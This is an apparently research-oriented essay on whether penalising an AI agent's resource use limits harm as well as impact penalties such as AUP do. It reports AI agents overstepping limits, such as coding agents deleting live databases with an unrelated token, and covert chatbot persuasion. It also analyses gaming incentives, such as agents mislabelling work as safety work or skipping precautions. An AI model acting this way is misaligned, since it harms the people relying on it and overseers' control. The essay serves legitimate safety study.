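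The cost per persuaded voter has probably fallen since 2025. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states offer residents, and a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The 2025 study had found no consistent difference. Using less compute would make an agent only slightly less persuasive, because a tenfold increase in a model's computing power adds only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

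Having an audience doesn't guarantee a large effect, however. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and had 3,160 registered voters use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users into three groups for another eight weeks. They instructed one group's chatbot to argue covertly against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

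If support for a $1,500 monthly payment is counted as a vote, the eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. But the rarity of these mentions doesn't fully explain the smaller effect. Among people who received at least one covert argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of that of the open conversation.

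Even within persuasion, on one subject and one platform, word count is a poor guide to effect. A covert mention was typically 54 words long, and users averaged two or three of them over the eight weeks, or roughly 100 to 160 words in total. The open conversation had 212 words on the subject. The covert treatment therefore used between half and three-quarters as much persuasive text as the open one, but shifted attitudes only about a tenth as much.

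Velez and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a chatbot could quietly change a country's politics, but their results don't put an upper limit on the effect of a conversation that uses few resources. Agents that raise funds or handle complaints deal with people who have already agreed to talk, and an agent that needs one engineer's approval doesn't need a large audience. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Getting a paid participant to change their mind about a policy is surely much easier than getting an engineer to skip a safety check, so the 48% figure doesn't apply to the engineer, although an attempt would use roughly the same resources.

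### One command with broad permissions

Persuasion depends on another person's decision. A command to a computer usually doesn't, and the best-documented examples come from coding agents that deleted data.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a platform for building software with AI. Fortune (2025) reported that during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the running system, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

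The most detailed case is from April 2026. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is an account by the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. It ran into a problem with a login credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It needed an access token to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to the job.

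Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but Railway, the company's cloud provider, gave every such token full authority over the account. The agent sent one three-line request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so the request deleted them too. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

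Customers arrived the next morning to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the data a few days later, apparently in full. Railway also changed its system so that deletions requested this way take effect only after 48 hours, and customers can undo them until then. The same three lines still use the same amount of an agent's resources, but they no longer destroy anything immediately. Measuring the agent's resource use wouldn't detect this difference in impact, because it comes entirely from Railway's settings.

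Later cases look similar, although the reports give fewer details:

- In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").
- In September 2026, the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, as TechRadar reported in *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*.
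- In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition, a case that Landymore (2026) covered in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. Tom's Hardware, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, put the loss at months of work.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved. Nobody has counted the comparable jobs that went well, and journalists pick the most dramatic failures, so we can't tell from these reports how common such accidents are. But the argument about an upper limit requires only that some commands that use little computing have large effects, and a handful of cases is enough to show that. None of the reports describes an agent with a resource penalty in its objective,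 but it is hard to see how such a penalty could have helped, since the whole deletion at PocketOS took less computing than an ordinary reply to a question.

An impact penalty might not have stopped it either. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. (A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one is plausible.) AUP relies on the agent's forecast, so the agent would have expected a small penalty if it was sure of this guess and a larger one if it had some doubt. If it thought there was a 5% chance of destroying live data, and losing the data had an impact of 50, the expected impact would be at least 2.5. A penalty on resource use, by contrast, is the same for sending three lines whatever the agent believes they will affect.

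### Releasing information

Suppose the agent at PocketOS had posted the token on a public website instead of using it. Posting that one line of text would have used about the same resources as the deletion. Anyone who read it could then have deleted the database, or copied the customers' details first, for their own reasons and with their own time and computers.

Like a command, a small piece of information can have a large effect, but for a different reason. Using a fact doesn't use it up, so one release can supply any number of people, who make further copies using their own resources. Releasing it is also very hard to undo. Unlike a leaked access token, which a provider can cancel, a description of how to make a poison or of a flaw in a widely used cipher can't be withdrawn. The length of a text doesn't indicate its effect, since a dangerous paragraph can use the same number of tokens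 as a harmless one.

False information can work just as well, as in plan C. Suppose the theatre agent spends its dollar promoting a post that falsely claims the rival venue has failed a fire inspection. If 5,000 people read it and 400 of them change their plans, the rival loses $10,000 at $25 a ticket. Readers who share the post spread it further for free, and the rival's staff have to spend Saturday answering calls about it.

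Something similar happened in May 2025 with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Velez and colleagues recount that Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. Each insertion added a few sentences to a reply that Grok was going to write anyway. The episode shows that a chatbot with an existing audience can spread a claim widely with almost no extra computation. It doesn't show that anyone believed the claim, and the experiment on covert persuasion suggests that stray remarks change few minds.

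### Counting what someone paid earlier

A defender of resource penalties could reply that these acts seem to use few resources only because others had already spent resources to make them possible. Developers spent heavily on training the model. PocketOS paid for its hosting and gave the agent its tools. A warning about a venue works only if it comes from a source that people trust, and trust takes years to earn. Perhaps an accurate total for each act would include a share of these earlier resources.

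The earlier costs are real, but adding them to the charge mostly doesn't affect the agent's choice. Let K be the cost of training the model. Every plan for filling the theatre uses the same model, so the score for plan p becomes

u(p) − μ(C(p) + K)

and K lowers all four scores by the same amount. The lie is still the cheapest. A large K could make the agent refuse the job altogether, but only if the agent avoids K by doing nothing. Dividing the cost among all of a model's uses makes it tiny anyway: $100 million over ten billion conversations is one cent each, and the cost of any given level of capability keeps falling.

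Access is different, because only some plans use it. The designer could penalize the agent for acquiring the token. But creating the token used no resources, so the penalty would have to reflect what someone could do with it. That requires working out which goals the token makes easier to achieve, which is the calculation behind AUP. The people at PocketOS would also have set the wrong penalty. Crane writes that they had no idea the token could delete anything and would never have stored it if they had known.

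Reputation is the most promising case, because an agent can use it up. If the false warning reduces the public's trust in the theatre, a charge for lost trust would apply to plan C and not to the posters. Velez and colleagues measured such a loss. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. But detecting this took a survey and a control group, and a lie that nobody notices uses up no trust. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up. A charge for lost trust would therefore be lowest for the agents that lie most convincingly.

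### Charging for what other people spend

The designer could instead add whatever other people spend because of the agent. Let r_j(p) be the resources that person j uses if the agent carries out plan p, and r_j(∅) the resources they use if it does nothing. The full charge is then

C⁺(p) = C(p) + the sum over everyone else of [r_j(p) − r_j(∅)]

This formula would correct the ranking of plan C if the numbers were accurate. Suppose the warning leads to an unnecessary fire inspection and a day of phone calls, which together cost $600. The plan's total cost is then $601, more than that of the posters or the simulation. The formula would also include the hours that Crane and his customers spent rebuilding their bookings in the PocketOS agent's costs.

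The $600 can't be metered, because r_j(∅) is what people would have spent in a world that didn't happen. When Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations, people who had only chatted about something non-political also gave money, so the researchers needed a control group of 341 participants to find out how much the AI had added. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people complete their final survey and still couldn't tell whether the covert chatbot had moved votes in the intended direction or the opposite one. An agent choosing a plan has a harder task, because it has no control group and must forecast the difference before it acts.

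To make that forecast for plan C, the agent has to predict who will read the warning, who will believe it and what they will do next. The designer also has to decide how far to follow the consequences. If the rival venue closes a year later, somebody's rent and retraining may have to be counted. Naiff and Goel identified the same problems for impact measures, and metering resources was meant to avoid them. A designer with a causal model good enough to calculate C⁺ could use it to estimate impact directly.

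Even a perfect forecast of spending would leave out much of the harm. The 400 people who switch venues move $10,000 of spending from the rival to the theatre, so total spending doesn't change and the charge for the switch is zero. Counting every shift in spending, whichever way the money moves, would give a charge of $20,000. But a good poster campaign that drew the same 400 people away from the rival would also be charged $20,000. The agent's job is to sell tickets, so every successful plan causes spending of this kind. Distinguishing the lie from the posters requires a judgement about how the agent won the audience over, which can't be made from the amounts alone.

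When an agent destroys something, the formula can also assign a smaller charge if the loss is permanent than if people repair it, because a loss that nobody repairs never appears as spending. If the Swedish producers edit their season again, the agent's charge includes months of extra work. If they give up and cancel it, they spend less than they would have without the accident, so the charge for their work is negative.

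A designer can partly address this problem without forecasting anything. The agent's logs already contain the number of people it contacts, the hours of unpaid work it requests and the number of files it deletes, and the objective could include a penalty for each. A penalty per contact makes sense for mass persuasion, where reaching people is the main obstacle. Plan C would incur a large penalty if the warning went to 5,000 people. But posters that 5,000 people walked past would incur the same penalty, and a single message persuading a dam operator to open the gate would incur almost none.

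## Costly but harmless actions, and the cost of taking care

A resource penalty can also deter actions that use a lot of resources but disturb very little. Long computations are the clearest example. A program that simulates ticket sales uses electricity, gives off heat and occupies processors that someone else might have wanted. Otherwise, its work stays in the machine's memory, and the program discards most of it. Running the simulation for a thousand times as long uses a thousand times the resources, but the program may still output only a single ticket price.

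Of the four plans for filling the theatre, the simulation had the lowest impact and the highest cost, $450. With μ at 0.0025 points per dollar, the agent would lose 1.125 points by running the simulation and could gain at most 1, so it would not run it. It would still be willing to buy $300 of posters, which have twice the impact.

### The Riemann hypothesis, imagined and proved

Minsky's imaginary machine consumes the Earth to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes Bostrom's version, in which the machine turns the solar system into computing matter.

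On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline, taken from the announcement, that runs about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his university's servers had checked all 175,187 files by the day after the release and found no errors.

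As of 21 November, Alpöge had not disclosed how much computing he used, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). The blogger had spent $1,300 on AI subscriptions and extras for a much smaller result, and guessed that the Riemann proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation. At the same prices, that guess implies a cost of at least $1.3 million.

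The figures are firmer for another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, which asks whether smooth fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's agents settled it in September 2026, using about 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). Including the other problems they attempted, the agents used 300 billion tokens, which Willison prices at $15 million at OpenAI's public rates for a different model. On that basis, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. This is a lot of money for one answer, but finding it did not require the agents to build over farmland.

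None of this refutes Minsky, because his machine, like the enchanted broom, never stops trying to make success slightly more likely. Nobody had given Claude a goal of that kind. Williams points out that the Riemann proof could now be wrong only if several checking programs all had unnoticed bugs. An agent like the broom would keep building checkers to rule that out. A resource penalty suits this danger very well, since almost any value of μ would stop the agent long before it grew to the size of a planet.

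It is difficult to choose a μ that also permits the proof. If solving the problem is worth at most 1 point, an agent will spend $6.5 million on it only if μ is below about 0.00000015 points per dollar. At that rate, the penalty for the $1 false warning about a rival theatre is almost zero. A μ of 0.001 limits the agent to $1,000, which is thousands of times too little for the search.

Uncertainty makes this worse, because the agent weighs the charge against its chance of success. Mowshowitz reports that Claude put the chance of an effort like Alpöge's working within 40 days at 0.05%. Suppose an agent believed this estimate, and its designer had set μ so that the agent would spend at most $6.5 million if success were certain. The agent would then spend at most 0.05% of that, or $3,250. Human experts could not have set the budget much better. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence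 Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

A failed search also uses resources. Claude had already tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August, but Anthropic says the attempt produced a useful result that nobody had requested, a proof that more than two-thirds of the zeros in question lie where the hypothesis predicts. A resource penalty would apply to the whole attempt, and a task reward given only for the full proof would not offset any of it.

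The designer could reduce the problem by penalising compute lightly and money paid to other people heavily. The agent could then search for proofs at length without being able to spend millions on adverts. This works as long as the computation is harmless.

### When the answer matters

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so looking for them is much like looking for a proof, and one could not distinguish the two by measuring processor time.

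The cryptographic findings give people a reason to replace equipment, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not, because mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true. The companies describe no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected. But they are moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and they support the US government's call for everyone else to hurry. The findings are therefore likely to create a great deal of work for people who had no part in them. They could do more harm if misused, so the companies have restricted access to them and are withholding their methods.

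So a long computation is harmless only if its output is harmless, or if the output stays with people who will handle it carefully. Even the harmlessness of the Riemann proof can be disputed. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He was worried about the methods, which he expects to make AI better at anything that can be definitely tested, including building more AI.

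Attainable utility preservation (AUP) could in principle distinguish the two results, since being able to read other people's encrypted messages would help an agent with a wide range of goals, while knowing where some zeros lie would help with very few. But AUP relies on a forecast, and an agent that could forecast what a search would find wouldn't need to run the search. A designer could apply the impact penalty again when the agent is about to publish or use its result, since by then the agent knows what it has found. Reapplying a resource penalty at that point wouldn't help, because resource use doesn't depend on what the search found.

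Discouraging such searches would not clearly make anyone safer either. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models this way because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Precautions such as these tests also use resources.

### Lowering the penalty until something useful happens

A stronger penalty makes an agent more cautious but less useful, so the designer has to decide how strong to make it. Turner suggested starting with a high penalty strength, λ, and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Turner also worked out that, for this to be safe, the impact measure must penalize catastrophic plans sufficiently more than reasonable ones.

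The theatre plans illustrate the condition. So far, all four have filled the theatre equally well. Suppose instead that they fill different shares of the seats, and that u is the share filled:

| Plan | Seats filled (u) | Cost | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| B. Heavy simulation | 0.80 | $450 | 1 |
| A. Posters and adverts | 0.90 | $300 | 2 |
| C. False warning about a rival | 0.95 | $1 | 40 |
| D. $50,000 credit line | 1.00 | $200 | 60 |

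When λ is above 0.8, every plan scores less than zero and the agent does nothing. Just below 0.8, it runs the simulation. At 0.1 it switches to the posters, which fill another tenth of the seats for one more unit of impact. The posters stay ahead until λ falls to

(1.00 − 0.90) / (60 − 2) ≈ 0.0017

and only then does the credit line overtake them. A designer who stops at the first useful plan gets the simulation. If the designer overshoots, λ can fall by a further factor of more than 400 before the agent does anything alarming. (The lie is never the best plan at any λ, because the credit line overtakes the posters first.)

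If the designer has only a resource penalty and lowers μ in the same way, the agent first chooses the lie, as soon as μ drops below 0.95 points per dollar. It switches to the credit line when μ reaches about 0.00025. It never chooses the simulation or the posters, because the lie fills more seats for less money. Raising μ from zero instead deters the simulation at about 0.0018, the posters at 0.003 and the credit line at 0.005, but the lie only at 0.95.

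Turner's general condition doesn't require a complete list of plans. Let u lie between 0 and 1, and let doing nothing score 0. If every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least I_cat, none of them can beat doing nothing until λ is below 1/I_cat. Next, let u_low be the worst result that the designer would accept, u_high the result of the best acceptable plan, and I_ok that plan's impact. Once λ is below (u_high − u_low)/I_ok, this plan beats every plan whose result is too poor to accept. The agent therefore reaches an acceptable plan first, with a safety margin of k, if

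I_cat / I_ok ≥ k / (u_high − u_low)

and k is greater than 1. In Turner's example, catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of reasonable plans, and the best and worst reasonable results differ by 0.3. This gives k = 3, so after a reasonable plan is sure to have appeared, λ can still fall to a third of its value before a catastrophe becomes possible.

Suppose the theatre's owner would accept filling 60% of the seats. Then u_high − u_low is 0.3, the less harmful bad plan has 20 times the impact of the posters, and k is 6. If we use cost instead of impact, the cheaper bad plan costs 1/300 as much as the posters, and k is 0.001. A designer who relies on cost would need the bad plans to be a thousand times more expensive before the procedure might work.

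Because the margin is a ratio, the designer should divide λ by a constant factor at each step rather than subtract a constant amount. Halving λ is safe when k is 6. This partly answers the objection from Lindner and colleagues to lowering λ in fixed steps. A designer who starts with too low a λ may already have passed the safe range. Turner proposed starting at a level that allows about as much impact as making one paperclip. He conceded that people would still have to estimate the ratio between catastrophic and reasonable impacts informally, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

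The same arithmetic gives a safety reason, apart from convenience, to keep harmless plans available. Compared with doing nothing, the credit line is worthwhile once λ is below 1/60, or 0.017. Compared with the posters, it is worthwhile only below 0.0017, because the posters already provide most of what the agent could gain. If the simulation and the posters were unavailable, the lie would become the best plan once λ fell to 0.024, about 14 times the value at which a bad plan first becomes best when they are available. A charge that makes harmless plans not worthwhile therefore removes some of the protection an impact penalty would have given.

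Penalizing harmless computations also gives the operator a reason to weaken the penalty. Turner gave competitive pressure as one reason to doubt that impact measures would help, since people skimp on safety measures that add overhead or make an agent less useful. An operator whose agent keeps refusing harmless computations will probably lower μ, which also weakens any restraint the penalty puts on wasteful or acquisitive plans.

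### Precautions cost something

The harmless actions discussed so far have been whole plans. Most plans can also be carried out with more or less care, and the careful version usually uses more resources. A backup takes storage, a test takes processor time, and a request for permission takes time while the agent waits for an answer.

Suppose a precaution costs c dollars and raises the expected task score by Δu. An agent with a resource penalty takes the precaution only if

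Δu > μc

This condition does not account for harm that the task score omits. In an example with invented figures, an agent has to clear old data off a server, and μ is 0.01 points per dollar.

| Precaution | Cost | Charge | Gain in task score | Does the agent take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label on the storage volume | $0.10 | 0.001 | 0.004 | yes |
| Run the full set of tests | $8 | 0.08 | 0.05 | no |
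| Ask the owner and wait two hours | $20 | 0.20 | 0.01 | no |
| Copy the data before deleting it | $3 | 0.03 | 0 | no |

If the designer lowers μ to 0.001, the penalty for the tests drops to 0.008 and the agent runs them. At 0.0004 it also asks the owner. But it won't copy the data at any positive μ, because the copy protects only other people and adds nothing to the score. With no resource penalty, the agent would be indifferent to the copy and might make one out of habit, but any penalty makes it choose the more dangerous option of skipping the copy.

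By discouraging precautions, a resource penalty can increase the harm from a single task. The effect is strongest for the precautions that matter most to outsiders. A penalty on time especially discourages asking permission, because people answer far more slowly than software does.

Checking can account for a large part of the resources a job uses. Willison reports that OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, and that another model then needed 17 more to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. For Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s, checking was the entire job. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, to produce a proof that a computer could verify in full. The blogger at Grey Enlightenment spent about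 16 days computing his own result and expected to need at least another month to formalize it.

If an agent were rewarded when readers accepted its proof, but had to pay for its processor time, it would have a reason to stop at the plain-language version whenever that version looked convincing enough. If the readers insisted on Lean, the check would be part of the task, and the agent would pay for the processor time to run it.

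### Charging for tokens and tool calls

A developer can also include the penalty for resource use in the training reward. For a language model that answers questions, the simplest version gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts μ for each token. This is meant to discourage rambling, and some of what a model writes is waste. But the penalty also applies to the tokens the model uses to check its work.

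Suppose a model's first draft is wrong 20% of the time, and each round of checking corrects half of the remaining errors. The first round raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.1, the second by 0.05, the third by 0.025, the fourth by 0.0125 and the fifth by about 0.006. If the penalty for one round's tokens is 0.01 points, the model scores highest by checking four times, which leaves an error rate of 1.25%. If the developer doubles the penalty, three rounds are best and the error rate is 2.5%. In general, each doubling of μ removes one round of checking and doubles the remaining errors.

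Four rounds of checking may be right for a trivia question, where a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good. If the model is calculating drug doses and an error does 50 points of damage, it should check nine times. It still stops at four because the training reward doesn't count harm to the patient.

If μ were far too high, wrong answers would become more common and the accuracy score would fall. But the score wouldn't fall if the model dropped checks that protect something the grader doesn't test. For example, a coding model might learn to list the contents of a folder before deleting the folder. If the grader tests only whether the new program runs, the listing lowers the reward slightly in every episode and never raises it. Training would tend to remove the habit, and the model's scores would improve as the habit disappeared.

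Penalties on tool calls, the requests an agent makes to read files, run programs or search the web, have the same problem to a greater degree. If every call carries the same penalty, reading a file before overwriting it is penalized twice as much as overwriting it unread. The agent can also reduce its penalty by packing many operations into one command. This removes the chance for a person or a monitoring program to stop the agent partway, as they could after the second of ten separate commands.

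It is harder to say how far such habits would spread. A model that has learned to be brief on arithmetic problems may or may not be hasty with a customer's database. Before and after adding the penalty for resource use, a developer could measure how often the model makes backups, checks files and asks for permission, along with the usual measures of accuracy and length.

### Exempting safety work

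The designer could simply stop charging for precautions. Let S(p) be the amount that plan p spends on backups, tests, checks and requests for permission. The agent then pays for everything else:

U(p) = u(p) − μ(C(p) − S(p))

This removes the agent's reason to skip the backup of the old data but gives it no reason to make one, so the agent is again indifferent.

It also gives agents a reason to label other work as safety work. The theatre agent could describe its $450 simulation as a test of whether the ticket prices were fair. A coding agent could do most of its job inside the test suite. An agent could keep spare copies of itself and call them backups. A meter records that a processor ran for an hour but not why, so somebody has to judge the purpose of each expense, which is much harder to automate than reading a bill.

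The exemption also weakens the overall limit. The agent will never plan to use more than 1/μ on ordinary work, but the formula puts no limit on S(p). The enchanted broom could exploit this without dishonesty. Looking into the cauldron to see whether it is full is a check, and checks are exempt, so the broom could enchant a thousand more brooms to keep looking. Exempting requests for permission has a similar drawback. If an agent asks about every trivial step, its supervisor will soon approve requests without reading them, and a persuasive agent could use the extra conversations to its advantage.

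Charging for safety work at a reduced rate keeps some limit in place. At a tenth of the normal rate, with μ at 0.001, the agent could spend up to $10,000 on precautions, and it could save at most 90% of the charge on other work by mislabelling it as safety work. But the agent would still skip the copy that helps only other people, because making it would incur a small charge.

Rewarding the agent for precautions would overcome that problem but create a new incentive. An agent that earned 0.05 points per backup would make unnecessary backups, and one that earned points for averting dangers might create dangers so that it could avert them.

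A better arrangement is to charge the agent the same amount for routine precautions whatever it does. The operator's system could copy the data before every job and add the $3 to the agent's bill. Every plan would then include the charge, so the agent couldn't save money by skipping the copy. The operator has to know in advance which precautions a job will need. This would work for nightly backups stored on a separate volume, but it would not have supplied the check that the PocketOS agent skipped, because nobody expected a routine job on a test copy to involve deleting a storage volume.

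## Evidence on how well resource totals predict effects

No published experiment seems to have compared what agents disturb under a resource penalty with what they disturb under an impact penalty in the same environment. The evidence is indirect. Some comes from agents that weren't penalized for using resources, and some from laws that use computing power as a sign of risk.

### Steps and side effects in SafeLife

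The SafeLife experiment comes closest to a direct comparison. For two of the tasks, Turner and colleagues reported how many steps each agent's episodes lasted and how much the agent disturbed the green cells. Since steps measure time, these figures show which agent a time penalty would have favoured.

| Task | AUP's steps compared with PPO | AUP's side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells, with more green cells around | 165% | 63% |
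| Build cells, with others appearing at random | 67% | 39% |

On the first task, the AUP agent took about 780 steps on average and did less damage than the agent trained on the task reward alone, which took 472. Ranking the agents' impact by time used would therefore have given the wrong order on this task, though it would have given the right order on the second. In another set of runs, a high enough λ made the AUP agent stop moving entirely, so it used all its available time and disturbed nothing.

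Two tasks provide very little evidence. These agents also had no incentive to save steps, and an agent with one might find shortcuts that neither of them used. A proper test would train some agents with a penalty for using steps or fuel and others with AUP, try many values of μ and λ, and compare side effects between agents that earned the same task reward. SafeLife would need some kind of fuel for this test, since time is the only resource its agents can run out of.

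### What agent benchmarks record

Benchmarks for language-model agents often record resource use or harm, but benchmarks that report both for the same runs are hard to find. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) records accuracy and cost for every run. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests 23 agents on designing specifications for real software projects, finds a rank correlation of 0.80 between an agent's score and its average cost per task. This is evidence that resource use predicts success, but not that it predicts harm. The correlation is also across agents, whereas a resource penalty depends on differences between one agent's plans for a single task.

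In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) recorded harm on 618 tasks in a simulated set of nine apps. They planted everyday hazards in the tasks, such as an email from a friend of the user asking for a change that the user didn't want. Their grader flags irreversible effects outside the task and any attempt to change data in an app that the task didn't need. With all the hazards present, the average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. "Cost" in their paper means the share of passes lost to a hazard, not money or tokens.

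In one of their hazards, the agent tries to make a change, such as sending a payment, and gets an error that doesn't show whether the change went through. The agent should check before trying again, because a blind retry might send the payment twice. Checking takes at least as many calls as retrying blindly, and one more if the first attempt did fail, so a penalty per call would favour the blind retry. Even without such a penalty, this hazard alone made the weaker models fail 34% of the tasks they had previously passed.

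Lia and Dipta's grader reads a log of every call, so a researcher could count the calls in each run and check whether runs with more calls do more damage on the same task. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, treats the cost of running an agent and the cost of its actions as separate quantities, partly because different people bear them. It recommends reporting the raw figures before combining them.

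### Training compute as a sign of risk

The largest use of a resource as a proxy for risk is in regulation. Governments wanted stricter rules for AI models that could cause serious harm, but nobody can measure that potential directly before a model exists, so legislators used the number of arithmetic operations in the model's training.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as the most concrete threshold now in force. Developers of such models have extra duties covering risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models date from August 2025 and their enforcement from August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI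 Act* (updated October 2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and has applied since January 2026. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the developers' claims. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards.

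Heim and Koessler made the main case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle verify it. They recommend using it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide what the developer must then do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a threshold spares smaller developers the burden of regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what people can measure, a description that also fits a resource penalty.

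Hooker made the case against in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly, so that the thresholds as governments had written them would probably fail to reduce risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that regulators rely on figures the developers report themselves, and that developers can get round a threshold by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. (A law could close this gap by counting the larger model's compute as well.)

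The evidence since 2024 supports much of Hooker's argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on the later stages of training for a smaller model. Models can also do more when they use more compute for each question, and *Beyond Training* finds that no existing threshold counts compute used after training. It concludes that the thresholds are still useful for initial screening, which is close to what Heim and Koessler proposed.

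A filter can still be useful if it ranks one pair of models in the wrong order, because the error only matters if the two models fall on opposite sides of the threshold. There is also some evidence for the filter. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which both train models with enormous amounts of compute, for details of recent safety incidents. But their models also have more users and more access than most, so they have more opportunities to cause an incident.

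As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability. One guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If a capability that concerns regulators takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, then after three years it would take 10²² at a tenfold rate, 1.25 × 10²⁴ at a rate of 2, and 8 × 10¹⁹ at a rate of 50. A regulator who wanted to keep the threshold at the same capability would have little basis for choosing the new number. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that compute-based rules will become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card can one day train a catastrophically dangerous model.

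These thresholds are weak evidence about resource penalties, whichever side is right. Training compute predicts what a model *can* do, but it is the same for every plan the agent considers. Even a threshold that sorted models perfectly by how dangerous they are would not show anything about which of a model's plans does the most harm.

The consequences of an error also differ. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some extra paperwork, and an evaluation can then show that the model is harmless. When a resource total is the only penalty in an agent's objective, nobody checks for an error before the agent picks its plan.

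### How a fixed charge weakens

Falling costs also affect a charge on the compute that an agent uses while working. If a job needs C₀ dollars of computing today, and the cost of doing the same job falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years the agent is charged

μC₀ / rᵗ

The limit of 1/μ stays the same in dollars, but it pays for rᵗ times as much work.

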